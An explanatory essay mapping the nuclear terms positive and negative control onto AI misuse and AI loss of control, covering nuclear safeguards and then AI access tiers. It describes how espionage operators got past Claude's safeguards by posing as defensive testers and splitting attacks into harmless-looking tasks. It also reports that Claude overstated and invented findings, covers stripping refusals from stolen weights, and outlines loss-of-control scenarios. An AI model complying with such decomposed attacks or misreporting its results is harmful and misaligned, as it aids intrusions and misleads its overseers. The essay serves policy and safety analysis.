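# Positive and negative control as terms for AI misuse and AI loss of control

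## What positive and negative control mean, and what the AI categories mean

Nuclear planners use the terms positive control and negative control for two assurances about their weapons. Positive control is the assurance that a system will be used, and will work, when a legitimate authority orders it. It fails if a missile crew receives a valid launch order and the missile stays in its tube. Negative control is the assurance that a system will not be used, or act, without a legitimate order. It fails if a missile launches when nobody with the right to order a launch has done so. Both terms have other meanings elsewhere in defence work, but they are used here in the nuclear sense.

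People may use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do harm (misuse), and AI systems may slip out of human control (loss of control). Nuclear planners have spent decades on machines that must obey the right people and nobody else, so their terms "positive control" and "negative control" may seem at first to fit these two dangers. Whether they do depends on what all four terms mean.

### Always and never

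The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the problem behind positive and negative control of nuclear weapons its usual name, the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always launch when the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. Feaver (1992) set out the dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians*, a book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons, and returned to it in an article of the same period, *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*. A state could easily satisfy "never" alone by taking its bombs apart, or "always" alone by letting every colonel launch them, but most measures that serve one demand weaken the other. Arceneaux gives a simple case in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*. A state that keeps its weapons fully assembled can fire them quickly, but it has removed a barrier to unwanted use, while a state that stores them in pieces is safer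 from its own officers but more exposed to an enemy's first strike.

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes a state's balance between positive and negative control as its answer to the always/never problem (NC3 means nuclear command, control and communications). Ideally, the highest political authority could enable the weapons at the moment of decision and at no other time. But communication links break in war, and codes may not get through. States therefore use negative controls that restrain the people who hold the weapons until someone lifts the restraint. Examples are a rule that several people must act together and a permissive action link, which is a coded lock on the warhead.

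Narang writes that positive control passes to the users when the restraints come off. Elsewhere in the same essay, he describes positive control as something that leaders hope to retain in a crisis. The two uses are consistent only if positive control means that the weapons will work when wanted, whoever holds them at the time, and not that the centre commands them.

The dilemma also doesn't specify who the proper authority is. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe a trilemma, whose third demand is that civilians control nuclear weapons far more strictly than conventional ones. If a general ordered a launch on his own initiative, it might satisfy "always" in a mechanical sense, because the missile flew when ordered. It would still be a breach if only the president, or someone the president had empowered, had the authority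 to give that order. Authorization has to come from someone entitled to give it, so neither kind of control has a clear meaning until somebody settles who that is.

### Fail safe and fail deadly

A state that leans towards negative control builds a force that fails safe, meaning that the weapons become unusable if the leaders are dead or out of reach. Scholars call this assertive command. Under delegative command, a state that leans towards positive control builds a force that fails deadly, so that those who hold the weapons can still use them when no leader answers. "Deadly" is slightly misleading, because the force remains usable but won't necessarily be used.

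Britain is the standard delegative case. In *The Fulcrum of Fragility*, Arceneaux and Feaver find this pattern throughout its nuclear history, first with bombers and since 1969 with submarines. On taking office, each prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", which is kept in a safe aboard every missile submarine and tells the commander what to do if contact with the political leadership is permanently lost. On patrol, the navy has complete control of the missiles, and no technical device prevents the crew from launching them. The missiles carry no targets in peacetime, but the crew has the targeting information on board. A launch could take days to prepare, but that delay doesn't make the force less delegative.

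China is at the assertive end. It has historically stored warheads apart from missiles, with a central depot serving smaller storage sites, and every increase in alert level seems to need approval from the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A political commissar oversees the stored warheads and releases them to missile units only on the top leadership's orders. Narang adds that Chinese units reportedly practise joining warheads to missiles and releasing them under the conditions that would follow a nuclear attack on China. The leadership would rather risk being unable to fire than give up control before the decision to launch. Some of this may be changing. A submarine would probably leave port with its missiles already armed, and Arceneaux and Feaver note that modernization has made Chinese procedures harder to determine.

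The British and Chinese cases differ more in ability than in authority. Narang defines delegation as ceding the ability to use the weapons, with or without the right to use them. A British crew has no more right to fire in peacetime than a Chinese one, but only discipline would stop the British crew.

Narang thinks the two-way split has done some damage, including to his own earlier work. Every state delegates at some point, because somebody has to fire the weapon, but states differ in when they do it. Britain and the Cold War United States delegated in peacetime. China would do so very late in a war. Pakistan, which fears a conventionally stronger India, seems to keep tight central control in peacetime. Early in a crisis, it would probably hand usable battlefield weapons to units in the field before India could cut the lines of communication. Narang suggests that if the central authority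 then stopped communicating, Pakistan might have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a missile battery would have to judge for himself whether the state's existence was at stake. Arceneaux and Feaver accept the point about timing and add a middle category, conditional control, for states that shift in this way.

A system can go from strong negative control to almost none within days, with no change to its hardware, because its owners have come to fear that the weapons won't fire when ordered more than they fear a mistake. The level of outside threat doesn't determine the balance between positive and negative control either. Britain kept its delegative arrangements after the Soviet Union collapsed, which Arceneaux and Feaver attribute mainly to the armed forces' long-standing part in nuclear decisions, and perhaps to some bureaucratic inertia. China stayed assertive despite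 serious threats from both superpowers. The public evidence for all of these descriptions is thin, and Narang says scholars have mostly inferred command arrangements from a state's broader strategy.

### Four outcomes

Feaver's dilemma involves two yes-or-no questions, whether a legitimate authority ordered use and whether use followed. The answers give four possible outcomes, two of which are failures.

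| | Use | No use |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate order** | Ordered and used: positive control holds | Ordered but not used: positive control fails |
| **No legitimate order** | Not ordered but used: negative control fails | Not ordered and not used: negative control holds |

Arceneaux distinguishes two ways an enemy could make positive control fail: preemption, which destroys the weapons, and decapitation, which kills the leaders or cuts their links to the forces so that no order can reach the intact weapons. Strictly speaking, a leader who dies before giving an order leaves the force in the bottom right-hand corner of the grid, with no order and no use. Planners still count that as a failure of "always", because the state wanted to retaliate and could not. Positive control therefore has to cover the process that produces an order as well as the machine that carries it out.

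Failures of negative control also take more than one form. Arceneaux, drawing on Feaver, divides unwanted use into accidental and unauthorized use. In accidental use, mishandling or poor design can set off a weapon that nobody meant to fire. In unauthorized use, the people who have custody decide to use the weapon. An officer may deliberately bypass the chain of command, or may fire without asking because enemy troops are about to overrun the position. Accidental and unauthorized use have different causes, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other. The grid puts them in the same cell because it records only that the act lacked a legitimate order.

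The "ordered and used" cell counts as a success even when the order is disastrous, because the grid doesn't distinguish good orders from bad ones. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that a decision must be legitimate, rational and well informed as well as authorized. Most of the engineering has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides. His example is Richard Nixon, who in his last days in office was drinking heavily, short of sleep and depressed. The defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the military not to act on White House orders, especially nuclear ones, unless he or the secretary of state had cleared them. Schlesinger later told an interviewer that he had only wanted to protect the proper chain of command from hotheads on the White House staff. If the stronger story is true, he deliberately arranged for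 positive control to fail, and few people would now blame him. Davis would build in a check of this kind by requiring a second, independent authority to agree before a president could use nuclear weapons first, unless Congress had already assented.

The boundary between the rows is also unclear, because a president can authorize use in advance. Eisenhower's 1957 instructions authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances when there was no time for the president to decide. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. They treat these instructions as a substitute for the order the president would have given, which makes use under them lawful. But the arrangement works only if the commander has everything needed to issue a valid launch order. Such a commander could make an unauthorized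 launch look authorized to everyone further down, so the people turning the keys could not tell which row of the grid the launch belonged in.

In the remaining cell, nothing happens, and every nuclear arsenal has spent nearly all of its existence there. A decade without incident is weak evidence for negative control, since luck can produce the same record as good safeguards. Narang warns that states that delegate confidently in peacetime grow complacent while the risk of unwanted use adds up over the years. A decade without incident is even weaker evidence for positive control, because no one can fully test whether a command system would survive a nuclear attack until the attack comes. Both terms refer to assurances about what a system would do under conditions that mostly do not arise, so a history of events can only partly support them.

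### Misuse and loss of control

AI misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause. AI loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, constrain or stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the emerging risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can carry out many kinds of task, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report is a review by more than 100 experts, and its advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations.

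Malicious use includes scams, blackmail, the manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes the category as cases where someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm. That definition excludes damage done through carelessness. It also applies whether or not the person had permission to use the system, which is the first thing a nuclear planner would want to know.

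Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside reliability challenges such as invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice. They use the term only when one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require three conditions. The system must be capable of undermining control, for example by evading oversight or carrying out long plans. It must tend to use that capability harmfully. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity, which depends partly on its permissions to run code, spend money or open accounts. In early 2026, using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. They also reported that experts disagreed widely about whether such scenarios were plausible at all.

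The more common worry is that the harmful propensity would come from misalignment, meaning that the system's goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Calling these the system's own goals means that nobody intended them and makes no claim about consciousness. Bengio and colleagues similarly define the relevant capabilities by observable outputs and their effects. They cite a modest experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent (a system that takes actions, often over many steps) to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

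The plain definition of loss of control is wider than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. Suppose an AI agent escapes its restrictions and its developer shuts it down three days later at little expense. This meets the plain definition because the responsible people could not stop the agent for those three days, but it does not meet the Safety Report's stricter definition because the recovery was inexpensive. Or suppose thieves copy a model and run it on their own machines. Its developer has lost control of that copy, but the thieves control it, so it is not outside *anyone's* control. Under the stricter definition, the theft leads to misuse if the thieves do harm with the model, but it does not lead to loss of control.

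The categories overlap too. Bengio and colleagues note that a person could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good. If that person meant harm and the system then escaped everyone's control, the episode would start as misuse and become loss of control. Some AI dangers fall outside both categories. Systemic risks, such as job losses, don't require anyone to commit a forbidden act. Bengio and colleagues also set aside "passive" loss of control, in which no system undermines human control but people gradually lose it by handing over so many decisions.

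### The mapping under test

A simple mapping pairs one nuclear term with misuse and the other with loss of control, but the pairing can go either way. In one version, misuse is a failure of negative control, because the wrong people have got the system to act, and loss of control is a failure of positive control, because the system no longer follows the right people's orders. The other version starts from the picture of a missile that launches itself. An AI system acting without orders then looks like a failure of negative control, and positive control is left to cover misuse, on the loose reasoning that the proper people should be directing the machine. Two readers could therefore map the same terms in opposite ways, which already counts against using them.

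No author appears to have published either version under these names, and the closest work does not extend the idea to AI. Davis notes that Jerome Conley, writing in 2007, described reforming nuclear command as adjusting the balance between positive and negative controls. Feaver and Geers apply the always/never dilemma to cyber conflict, but expect it to fit less well there. The American military has prepared for nuclear war since Hiroshima and Nagasaki without fighting one, whereas American networks are under attack almost all the time. The mapping onto AI is therefore a proposal, with no settled wording and no published defense.

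The nuclear terms sort events by whether a legitimate order existed and whether use followed. The AI categories sort them by whether the harm came from a person's intent or a fault in the system. The proposal can succeed only if these two classifications match in practice, which they might. Cases of misuse would have to cluster in one of the grid's two failing cells, and cases of loss of control in the other.

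## Which dangers nuclear negative control was built to stop

One version of the mapping treats an AI system that acts without orders as a failure of negative control, like a missile that launches itself. One could object that nuclear planners worried about thieves, unstable officers and unreliable allies, not about such a missile, so negative control only meant keeping the wrong people from using the weapon. American safeguards are a good test of this objection because the US government publishes a fair amount about them, including rules that list the dangers they are meant to stop.

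### Coded locks

The permissive action link (PAL) fits the objection best. It is a switch, inside a nuclear weapon or attached to it, that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Steven Bellovin's survey of the open literature on PALs, hosted by Columbia University, lists the people a PAL should stop: terrorists with a stolen bomb, deranged American officers, and allies who share custody of American weapons and may have their own uses for them. Bellovin claims no expertise in weapon design, and most of the engineering is secret, but he draws on published histories and some declassified papers.

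The locks were originally meant to stop allies from using American nuclear weapons without permission. In one account, whose details are hazy, an American inspection team found aircraft in Germany and Turkey ready to take off with working nuclear weapons aboard and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead, and later argued for PALs in a 1961 memo.

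The American military resisted PALs for a long time. It eventually accepted them because it could disperse locked weapons in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, and still control their use. In this case, tighter negative control also helped positive control, which is unusual. Even then, installation was slow. When two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey) fought in 1974, the defense secretary learned that many battlefield weapons had no PALs and that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Bellovin also reports that the "secret unlock code" at US missile silos was 00000000.

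By the early 1970s, planners had recognized the threat from insiders too, and by 1976 or 1977 they had put coded controls on bombers and strategic missiles. The navy resisted these controls for longer because thieves had little chance of seizing a warhead at sea, no foreigners had custody of it, and a submarine might not receive a code when it needed one. It relied instead on a procedure that required several keys and most of the crew. The navy has since added a coded system, and *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, now lists submarines among the forces that need an outside authorization code to launch.

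The first locks on nuclear weapons used three-digit combinations, and a later four-digit version let two people each hold half the combination. Electromechanical switches followed, with codes of four and then six digits, and the latest type that Bellovin describes takes twelve. Because short codes can be guessed, later models disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. Designers worried more about a thief who would ignore the keypad and rewire the bomb. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory worked on a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone interfered with the lock. On the two most advanced types, a bypass attempt makes the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilds it. According to a 1987 account, even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code.

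Official manuals describe PALs more modestly. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says they "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts" while making authorized use easier, and its *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) repeats the phrase. The length of the delay is classified. A delay is useful only if someone arrives before it ends, so the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) requires measures to help recapture lost or stolen weapons.

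A PAL checks whether someone has the code, not whether they are authorized to use the weapon. A 1975 government paper, which the online archive The President and the Bomb lists as *NSA Categories of DOE Designed PAL Systems*, describes PALs as supplements to administrative controls that make access to the weapon depend on "code possession". A thief could therefore unlock a weapon with the code, and even a lawful commander could not unlock it without one. For this reason, the military separates the message that unlocks a weapon from the message that authorizes its use. According to Bellovin, the unlocking codes are fairly widely distributed, though not to individual weapon commanders, while far fewer people hold the authorization codes.

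PALs belong to a larger group of measures that American officials call use control. The Department of Energy order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (5 August 2026) defines use control as equipment and procedures that let authorized people use a nuclear explosive promptly and that stop or delay an unauthorized detonation. Some weapons have a command disablement system, which lets the people guarding them disable essential parts without an explosion. Some have an active protection system, which senses tampering and destroys critical parts without a human decision.

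Use control serves positive as well as negative control. The Energy Department's 2024 order also guards against "denial of authorized use", in which somebody tampers with a weapon so that it will not work when the president wants to use it.

### Screening, pairs and guards

A code does not protect against someone who legitimately works on the weapon. The two-person rule requires at least two certified people who understand the task to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized actions", in the words of the Department of Defense handbook. The second person is there to catch mistakes as well as sabotage. People cleared to see secret material on how to bypass a weapon's protections may not serve on a two-person team with access to a nuclear weapon.

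Both departments screen people before they join such a team. Officials investigate the candidate's background, arrange a medical evaluation, review the personnel file, confirm professional qualifications and hold an interview. They keep evaluating people afterwards and remove those who no longer meet the standard. The screening guards against unreliable people, whether or not they have bad intent. A spy might fail it, but so might a loyal officer who is ill, incompetent or losing his judgement.

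Guards, barriers and custody rules protect a nuclear weapon from unauthorized people, but they would not stop it from detonating in a fire. The Defense Department's rules start with denying access. If that fails, guards must take "any and all actions necessary" to regain control immediately. Fences, sensors and patrols slow an attacker long enough for armed forces to respond, and the department tests these defenses with exercises in which one force attacks and another defends. The organization with custody of a weapon is responsible for its movement and for access to it, and must keep it secure.

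Under *AFI 91-106* (2019), the U.S. Air Force also studies its nuclear systems for weak points that "an agent or agents could exploit" to bring about an unauthorized launch. "Agent" here has its older sense of somebody acting against the system, not an AI agent.

### Warheads that survive a crash

In 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two large nuclear weapons crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to Bellovin, the impact set off all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of them. Nobody had tried to use the weapon, and no lock or background check would have helped. Only the design of the warhead can protect against this kind of accident.

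One hazard is that a bullet or a fire could set off the conventional explosive around the fissile core at a single point. A full nuclear explosion requires this explosive to detonate in a precise way. American warheads must be "one-point safe", which means that a detonation at one point has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. Some warheads also use an explosive that shock and heat are very unlikely to set off. It is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind, so designers leave it out of weapons whose military role doesn't allow the extra weight and size.

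Stray electricity is the other main hazard, because a current that reached the detonators could set off the weapon as designed. Designers enclose the critical parts in a barrier that blocks lightning and power surges, and they let current in only through gateways called stronglinks. One stronglink opens when a person enters a special pattern of pulses, which must not be stored in the weapon. Another opens when the weapon senses the expected flight, which for a missile warhead is strong acceleration, a period of free fall and then deceleration. A wrong pattern locks the stronglink.

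A fierce enough fire could destroy the barrier itself, so the design includes weaklinks. These are parts that the weapon needs to detonate and that fail early, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. Heat that could get past the stronglinks will already have destroyed the weaklinks, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

Bellovin quotes the physicist Sidney Drell on the arithmetic. Analysis and tests gave confidence that a single stronglink would fail to isolate the warhead less than once in a thousand times. The requirement for the whole weapon in an accident is at most one premature detonation in a million, so designers use two stronglinks:

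1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that whatever defeats one link does not make the other more likely to fail, so designers give the links different patterns. The requirement for normal conditions is stricter, at most one premature detonation in a billion weapon lifetimes. These are design requirements supported by tests and models, because there have been far fewer than a million nuclear weapon accidents.

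The handbook distinguishes this kind of safety from reliability. After a severe enough accident, such as a plane crash, designers no longer require a warhead to work ("always"), but they still require that it not explode ("never").

The pulse pattern is also direct evidence that at least this part of "never" was not designed to stop wrongdoers. Bellovin notes that the pattern is usually unclassified, and takes this as good evidence that it is not part of a security system. Publishing it would make no sense if it worked like the combination of a lock meant to keep out thieves. If the danger is lightning, publication does no harm, because it doesn't make lightning any more likely to produce the pattern.

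### The dangers in the official standards

The Defense Department has custody of a nuclear weapon for most of its life and judges its safeguards against four standards for "surety", the official word for safety, security and control together. The standards call for "positive measures", which are deliberate safeguards and have no special connection with positive control. In the department's press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the senior official Deborah Rosenblum said the standards had not substantively changed since 1960.

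In the older wording, three of the standards cover accidents, deliberate acts without proper orders, and inadvertent acts, and the fourth requires "adequate security". The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) capitalizes DELIBERATE and INADVERTENT so that readers don't confuse them. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) keeps the same four standards.

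The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (December 2024) keeps three of the standards unchanged and rewrites the one on security. The security standard now calls for preventing unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized arming, launch or release. It therefore covers an intruder who works through software and never comes near the weapon, although the glossary still defines unauthorized access as close physical proximity. The changes take effect only when the department and the armed services have published rules for carrying them out.

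The Energy Department, whose nuclear agency designs, builds and dismantles the warheads, lists six standards in its August 2026 order. The table below sorts all of these standards by danger.

| Danger | Defense Department, older wording | Defense Department, December 2024 | Energy Department, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | No nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident, or one that a crew jettisons | Unchanged | Two independent safeguards against every credible route to an unintended detonation; new designs must withstand an "adverse environment" |
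| **Inadvertent act** | No inadvertent arming, launch or release | Unchanged | The same two safeguards; new designs must withstand unauthorized acts, including unintended ones |
| **Deliberate unauthorized act** | No deliberate arming, launch or release without proper orders | Unchanged, with an added ban on unauthorized physical or digital access and actions | Safeguards against unauthorized access, damage, misuse and malevolent acts; new designs must prevent detonation after an unauthorized act and should prevent deliberate unauthorized use |
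| **Theft or loss** | "Adequate security", with no danger specified | Loss through unauthorized access or actions | Safeguards against theft |

No entry in the top two rows depends on someone intending harm. The Energy Department's order defines an adverse environment to include human error, deliberate acts, equipment malfunction and accidents. It also defines an unauthorized act as any action that proper authority has not approved, whether or not the person meant harm, so a technician who skips a step in a procedure has committed one.

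The objection is partly right. For safety purposes, the Energy Department considers unauthorized acts without ill intent, such as slips and errors. For use control, it considers only acts that are both deliberate and malevolent, and its 2024 order on use control "primarily addresses malevolent, unauthorized acts". But an accidental detonation is also a failure of negative control, so the crash protections belong to it even though the Energy Department files them under safety. Anyone who treats negative control as another name for use control will miss this and conclude that it is only about bad people.

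The 2024 Defense Department instruction introduces its four standards as a way of preventing "deliberate unauthorized use", though two of the four are about accidents and inadvertent acts. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes the same standards more accurately, as preventing "accidental or unauthorized" use.

"Never" is also less absolute than it sounds. The Defense Department defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen. The Energy Department acknowledges that absolute prevention "cannot be guaranteed" but keeps it as a primary goal.

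### "Otherwise" and "unauthorized personnel"

Scholars word the "never" requirement in different ways, and some wordings are much narrower than the standards. Narang writes that states need their weapons to be usable whenever they want them and "to never be used otherwise". "Otherwise" covers any cause, including a thief, a rogue colonel, a dropped bomb or a short circuit.

Shahar Avin and S.M. Amadae wrote the chapter *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* for a volume that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published in May 2019. They suggest that nuclear deterrence presumably needs a policy that always lets authorized personnel detect threats and respond, while "never allowing unauthorized personnel to launch nuclear weapons". Taken literally, the second part of this policy covers only launches by unauthorized personnel. A bomb that exploded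 in a hangar fire would not violate it, because nobody had launched anything. A launch that began with a computer fault would not clearly violate it either.

Avin and Amadae wrote narrowly because they were describing a security policy for computer systems, in a chapter about adversaries who might use machine learning to break into nuclear networks or influence the people around them. They likewise explain the two-person rule as a way to force an attacker to compromise two insiders instead of one, and leave out the honest mistakes that the Defense Department also expects the second person to catch. Their sentence works well enough as a rule for keeping intruders out, but it would be a poor general definition of negative control and is weak evidence that nuclear planners thought only about people. The standards support Narang's "otherwise", and they are better evidence because engineers and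 crews have to meet them.

### A weapon with no aims

These safeguards all assume that the weapon has no goals of its own. PALs keep people from arming it, and guards keep people away from it. The two-person rule and the screening programmes guard against the failings of the people who handle it. Stronglinks and weaklinks protect it from fire, shock and stray current. In each case the danger comes from a person, the surroundings or a broken part, and the weapon is an object that has to be kept in a safe state.

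The closest thing to an exception is the Energy Department's concern with its supply chain. The 2024 order requires protection against components with malicious content that could override use control or interfere with the weapon's functions. A weapon with such a component might do something that none of its legitimate owners had chosen. But someone would have planted the component, and the order treats this as subversion by an adversary. Its remedies are suited to a human enemy, such as vetting suppliers, sharing intelligence and checking parts for tampering.

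Equipment malfunction, which is on the Energy Department's list of hazards, comes from inside the weapon, but it has no purpose either. The stronglink calculation depends on this lack of purpose. Lightning that gets through one link is not directed at the other, so engineers can multiply the two small probabilities of failure to get a very small probability that both links fail. They could not do this for something that was trying to open both.

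## How AI misuse fits the two terms

Whether AI misuse counts as a failure of negative control depends on who had permission to use the system, and for what. Misuse begins with a person who intends harm, and nuclear planners designed locks, guards and screening with such people in mind. But negative control concerns acts without a legitimate order, and many people who could do harm with an AI system have permission to use it.

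### Stolen accounts and stolen models

Suppose a thief steals a company's login to an AI service and uses it to write malicious code. The thief has no permission to use the system, so it acts without a legitimate order and negative control fails. Feaver's written testimony to the US Senate, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), described coded locks as a way to stymie "anyone stealing" a weapon. A login protects an AI service in the same way and has the same weakness, because a thief who has the code can still get in. One remedy is a hardware security key, a small physical device that the user needs as well as the password. OpenAI said in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that from 1 September it would require these keys for every individual account in Daybreak, its access programme for cybersecurity professionals.

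Stealing the model itself is more serious. A model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. A developer can close a stolen account, but it cannot shut down a copy on someone else's machines. The developer also loses most of its safeguards, since its request filters and the staff who investigate suspicious accounts do not cover the copy. The copy keeps the model's trained tendency to refuse, but a thief can train that away. Attackers can already do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Some security researchers complain that attackers use such models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

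Encryption is the closest AI equivalent to the nuclear locks that disable a weapon when someone tries to bypass them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with its model GPT-6 Astra, lists encryption of saved copies among the steps the company took to secure its development. A thief cannot run an encrypted copy without the key. But the developer's own computers need a decrypted copy to run the model, so an intruder who got far enough into them might still take a usable one.

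Both kinds of theft fit negative control closely. The term fits much less well when a developer publishes the weights, because the developer has then given everyone the ability to use the model and there is no unauthorized person left to keep out. A criminal who downloads the model might break its licence, but would not have to get past any barrier.

### A customer with a forbidden purpose

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's Claude models carry out programming tasks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic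 confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Human operators chose the targets and built a framework that connected Claude to ordinary security tools, most of them open source, and broke each attack into small technical tasks. Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be doing defensive testing. Each task looked harmless on its own, and the operators withheld the wider context.

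Claude then did most of the hands-on work. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. At its busiest, it carried out several operations per second. At a few points, people approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorized the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack.

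Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. The estimate doesn't measure Claude's share of the decisions. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Claude had a great deal of freedom in how to carry out the attacks, but people decided whom to attack and what to steal.

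Anthropic says it banned the accounts but doesn't say who opened or paid for them. If the group stole them, this would be another theft. If it opened them in the ordinary way, its members had permission to use Claude, but not to spy with it. In that case, negative control held if authorization depends only on who is using the system, because GTG-1002's instructions were legitimate orders from a customer. If authorization also depends on what the system is used for, negative control failed thousands of times, because none of the instructions was legitimate.

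Nuclear planners avoid much of this ambiguity because, below the president, they authorize particular acts. A screened and certified missile crew has permission to sit at the console, but not to launch. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the launch order the crew would need. The order gives the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove it is genuine, and codes that unlock the weapons, reportedly in only about 150 characters. An AI customer, by contrast, has standing permission to make any number of requests within general rules, and usually nobody approves each one. The closest nuclear parallel to GTG-1002 is an officer with proper access who fires without an order, which planners would certainly call a failure of negative control.

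A user's purpose is much harder to check than their identity. A hired security tester and a spy may run the same scan with the same tool, and the difference is whether the target's owner agreed to it. In its guidance on trusted access, OpenAI limits such work to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. Permission to use the AI therefore depends partly on permission from a third party. GTG-1002's operators lied about this kind of permission.

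Whether control failed also depends on whose authority counts as legitimate. For the attackers, both positive and negative control largely held, apart from the invented results. Claude worked when they told it to and sent its findings for human review at what Anthropic calls "authorization gates". For Anthropic, negative control failed.

### Permission by tier

Developers have responded by giving different customers different permissions. OpenAI already had a trusted-access programme for security work before August 2026, when it divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for specialists who test systems by attacking them. OpenAI also measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several software flaws into one attack.

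| Access | What the customer gets | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | GPT-5.6 Sol, with filters that screen cybersecurity requests | 1.5% |
| **Daybreak Blue** | GPT-5.6 Sol, without those filters | 2.0% |
| **Daybreak Red** | GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

The test is OpenAI's own and covers only the most sensitive requests, so it doesn't show how useful Blue is for everyday defensive work. In the test, removing the filters made almost no difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol's training leads it to refuse nearly all of these requests anyway. OpenAI therefore had to train a different model to give specialists more help.

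OpenAI controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations. The identity and security checks concern who the customer is, while the restrictions and attestations concern what the access is for. But an attestation is only a formal promise, and GTG-1002's operators would presumably have signed one. Monitoring can expose a false promise only after the customer has started work.

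OpenAI applied the same approach to GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The version for ordinary customers refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks", Fortune (2026) reported at its release. Full access went first to a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organizations, Fortune reported.

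Refusals don't block every forbidden request, even from customers outside the privileged tiers. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters and later investigation to catch the rest. It also has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so customers can lose permissions as well as gain them through verification.

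Anthropic has been more restrictive with its Mythos model, limiting it to around 50 organizations, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). OpenAI tightened its own top tier again in November 2026, releasing GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers. The Vanguard USA, citing the news site CyberScoop, reports that the new safeguards include having the model check in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. If a check-in can hold up the request, it is a step towards the nuclear practice of authorizing each act.

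Access tiers address only part of the danger OpenAI describes. The company distinguishes malicious people using Astra from unauthorized actions by the model itself, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports. Checking customers does little about the second danger, because an honest customer's agent may still go beyond its instructions.

### Planted instructions

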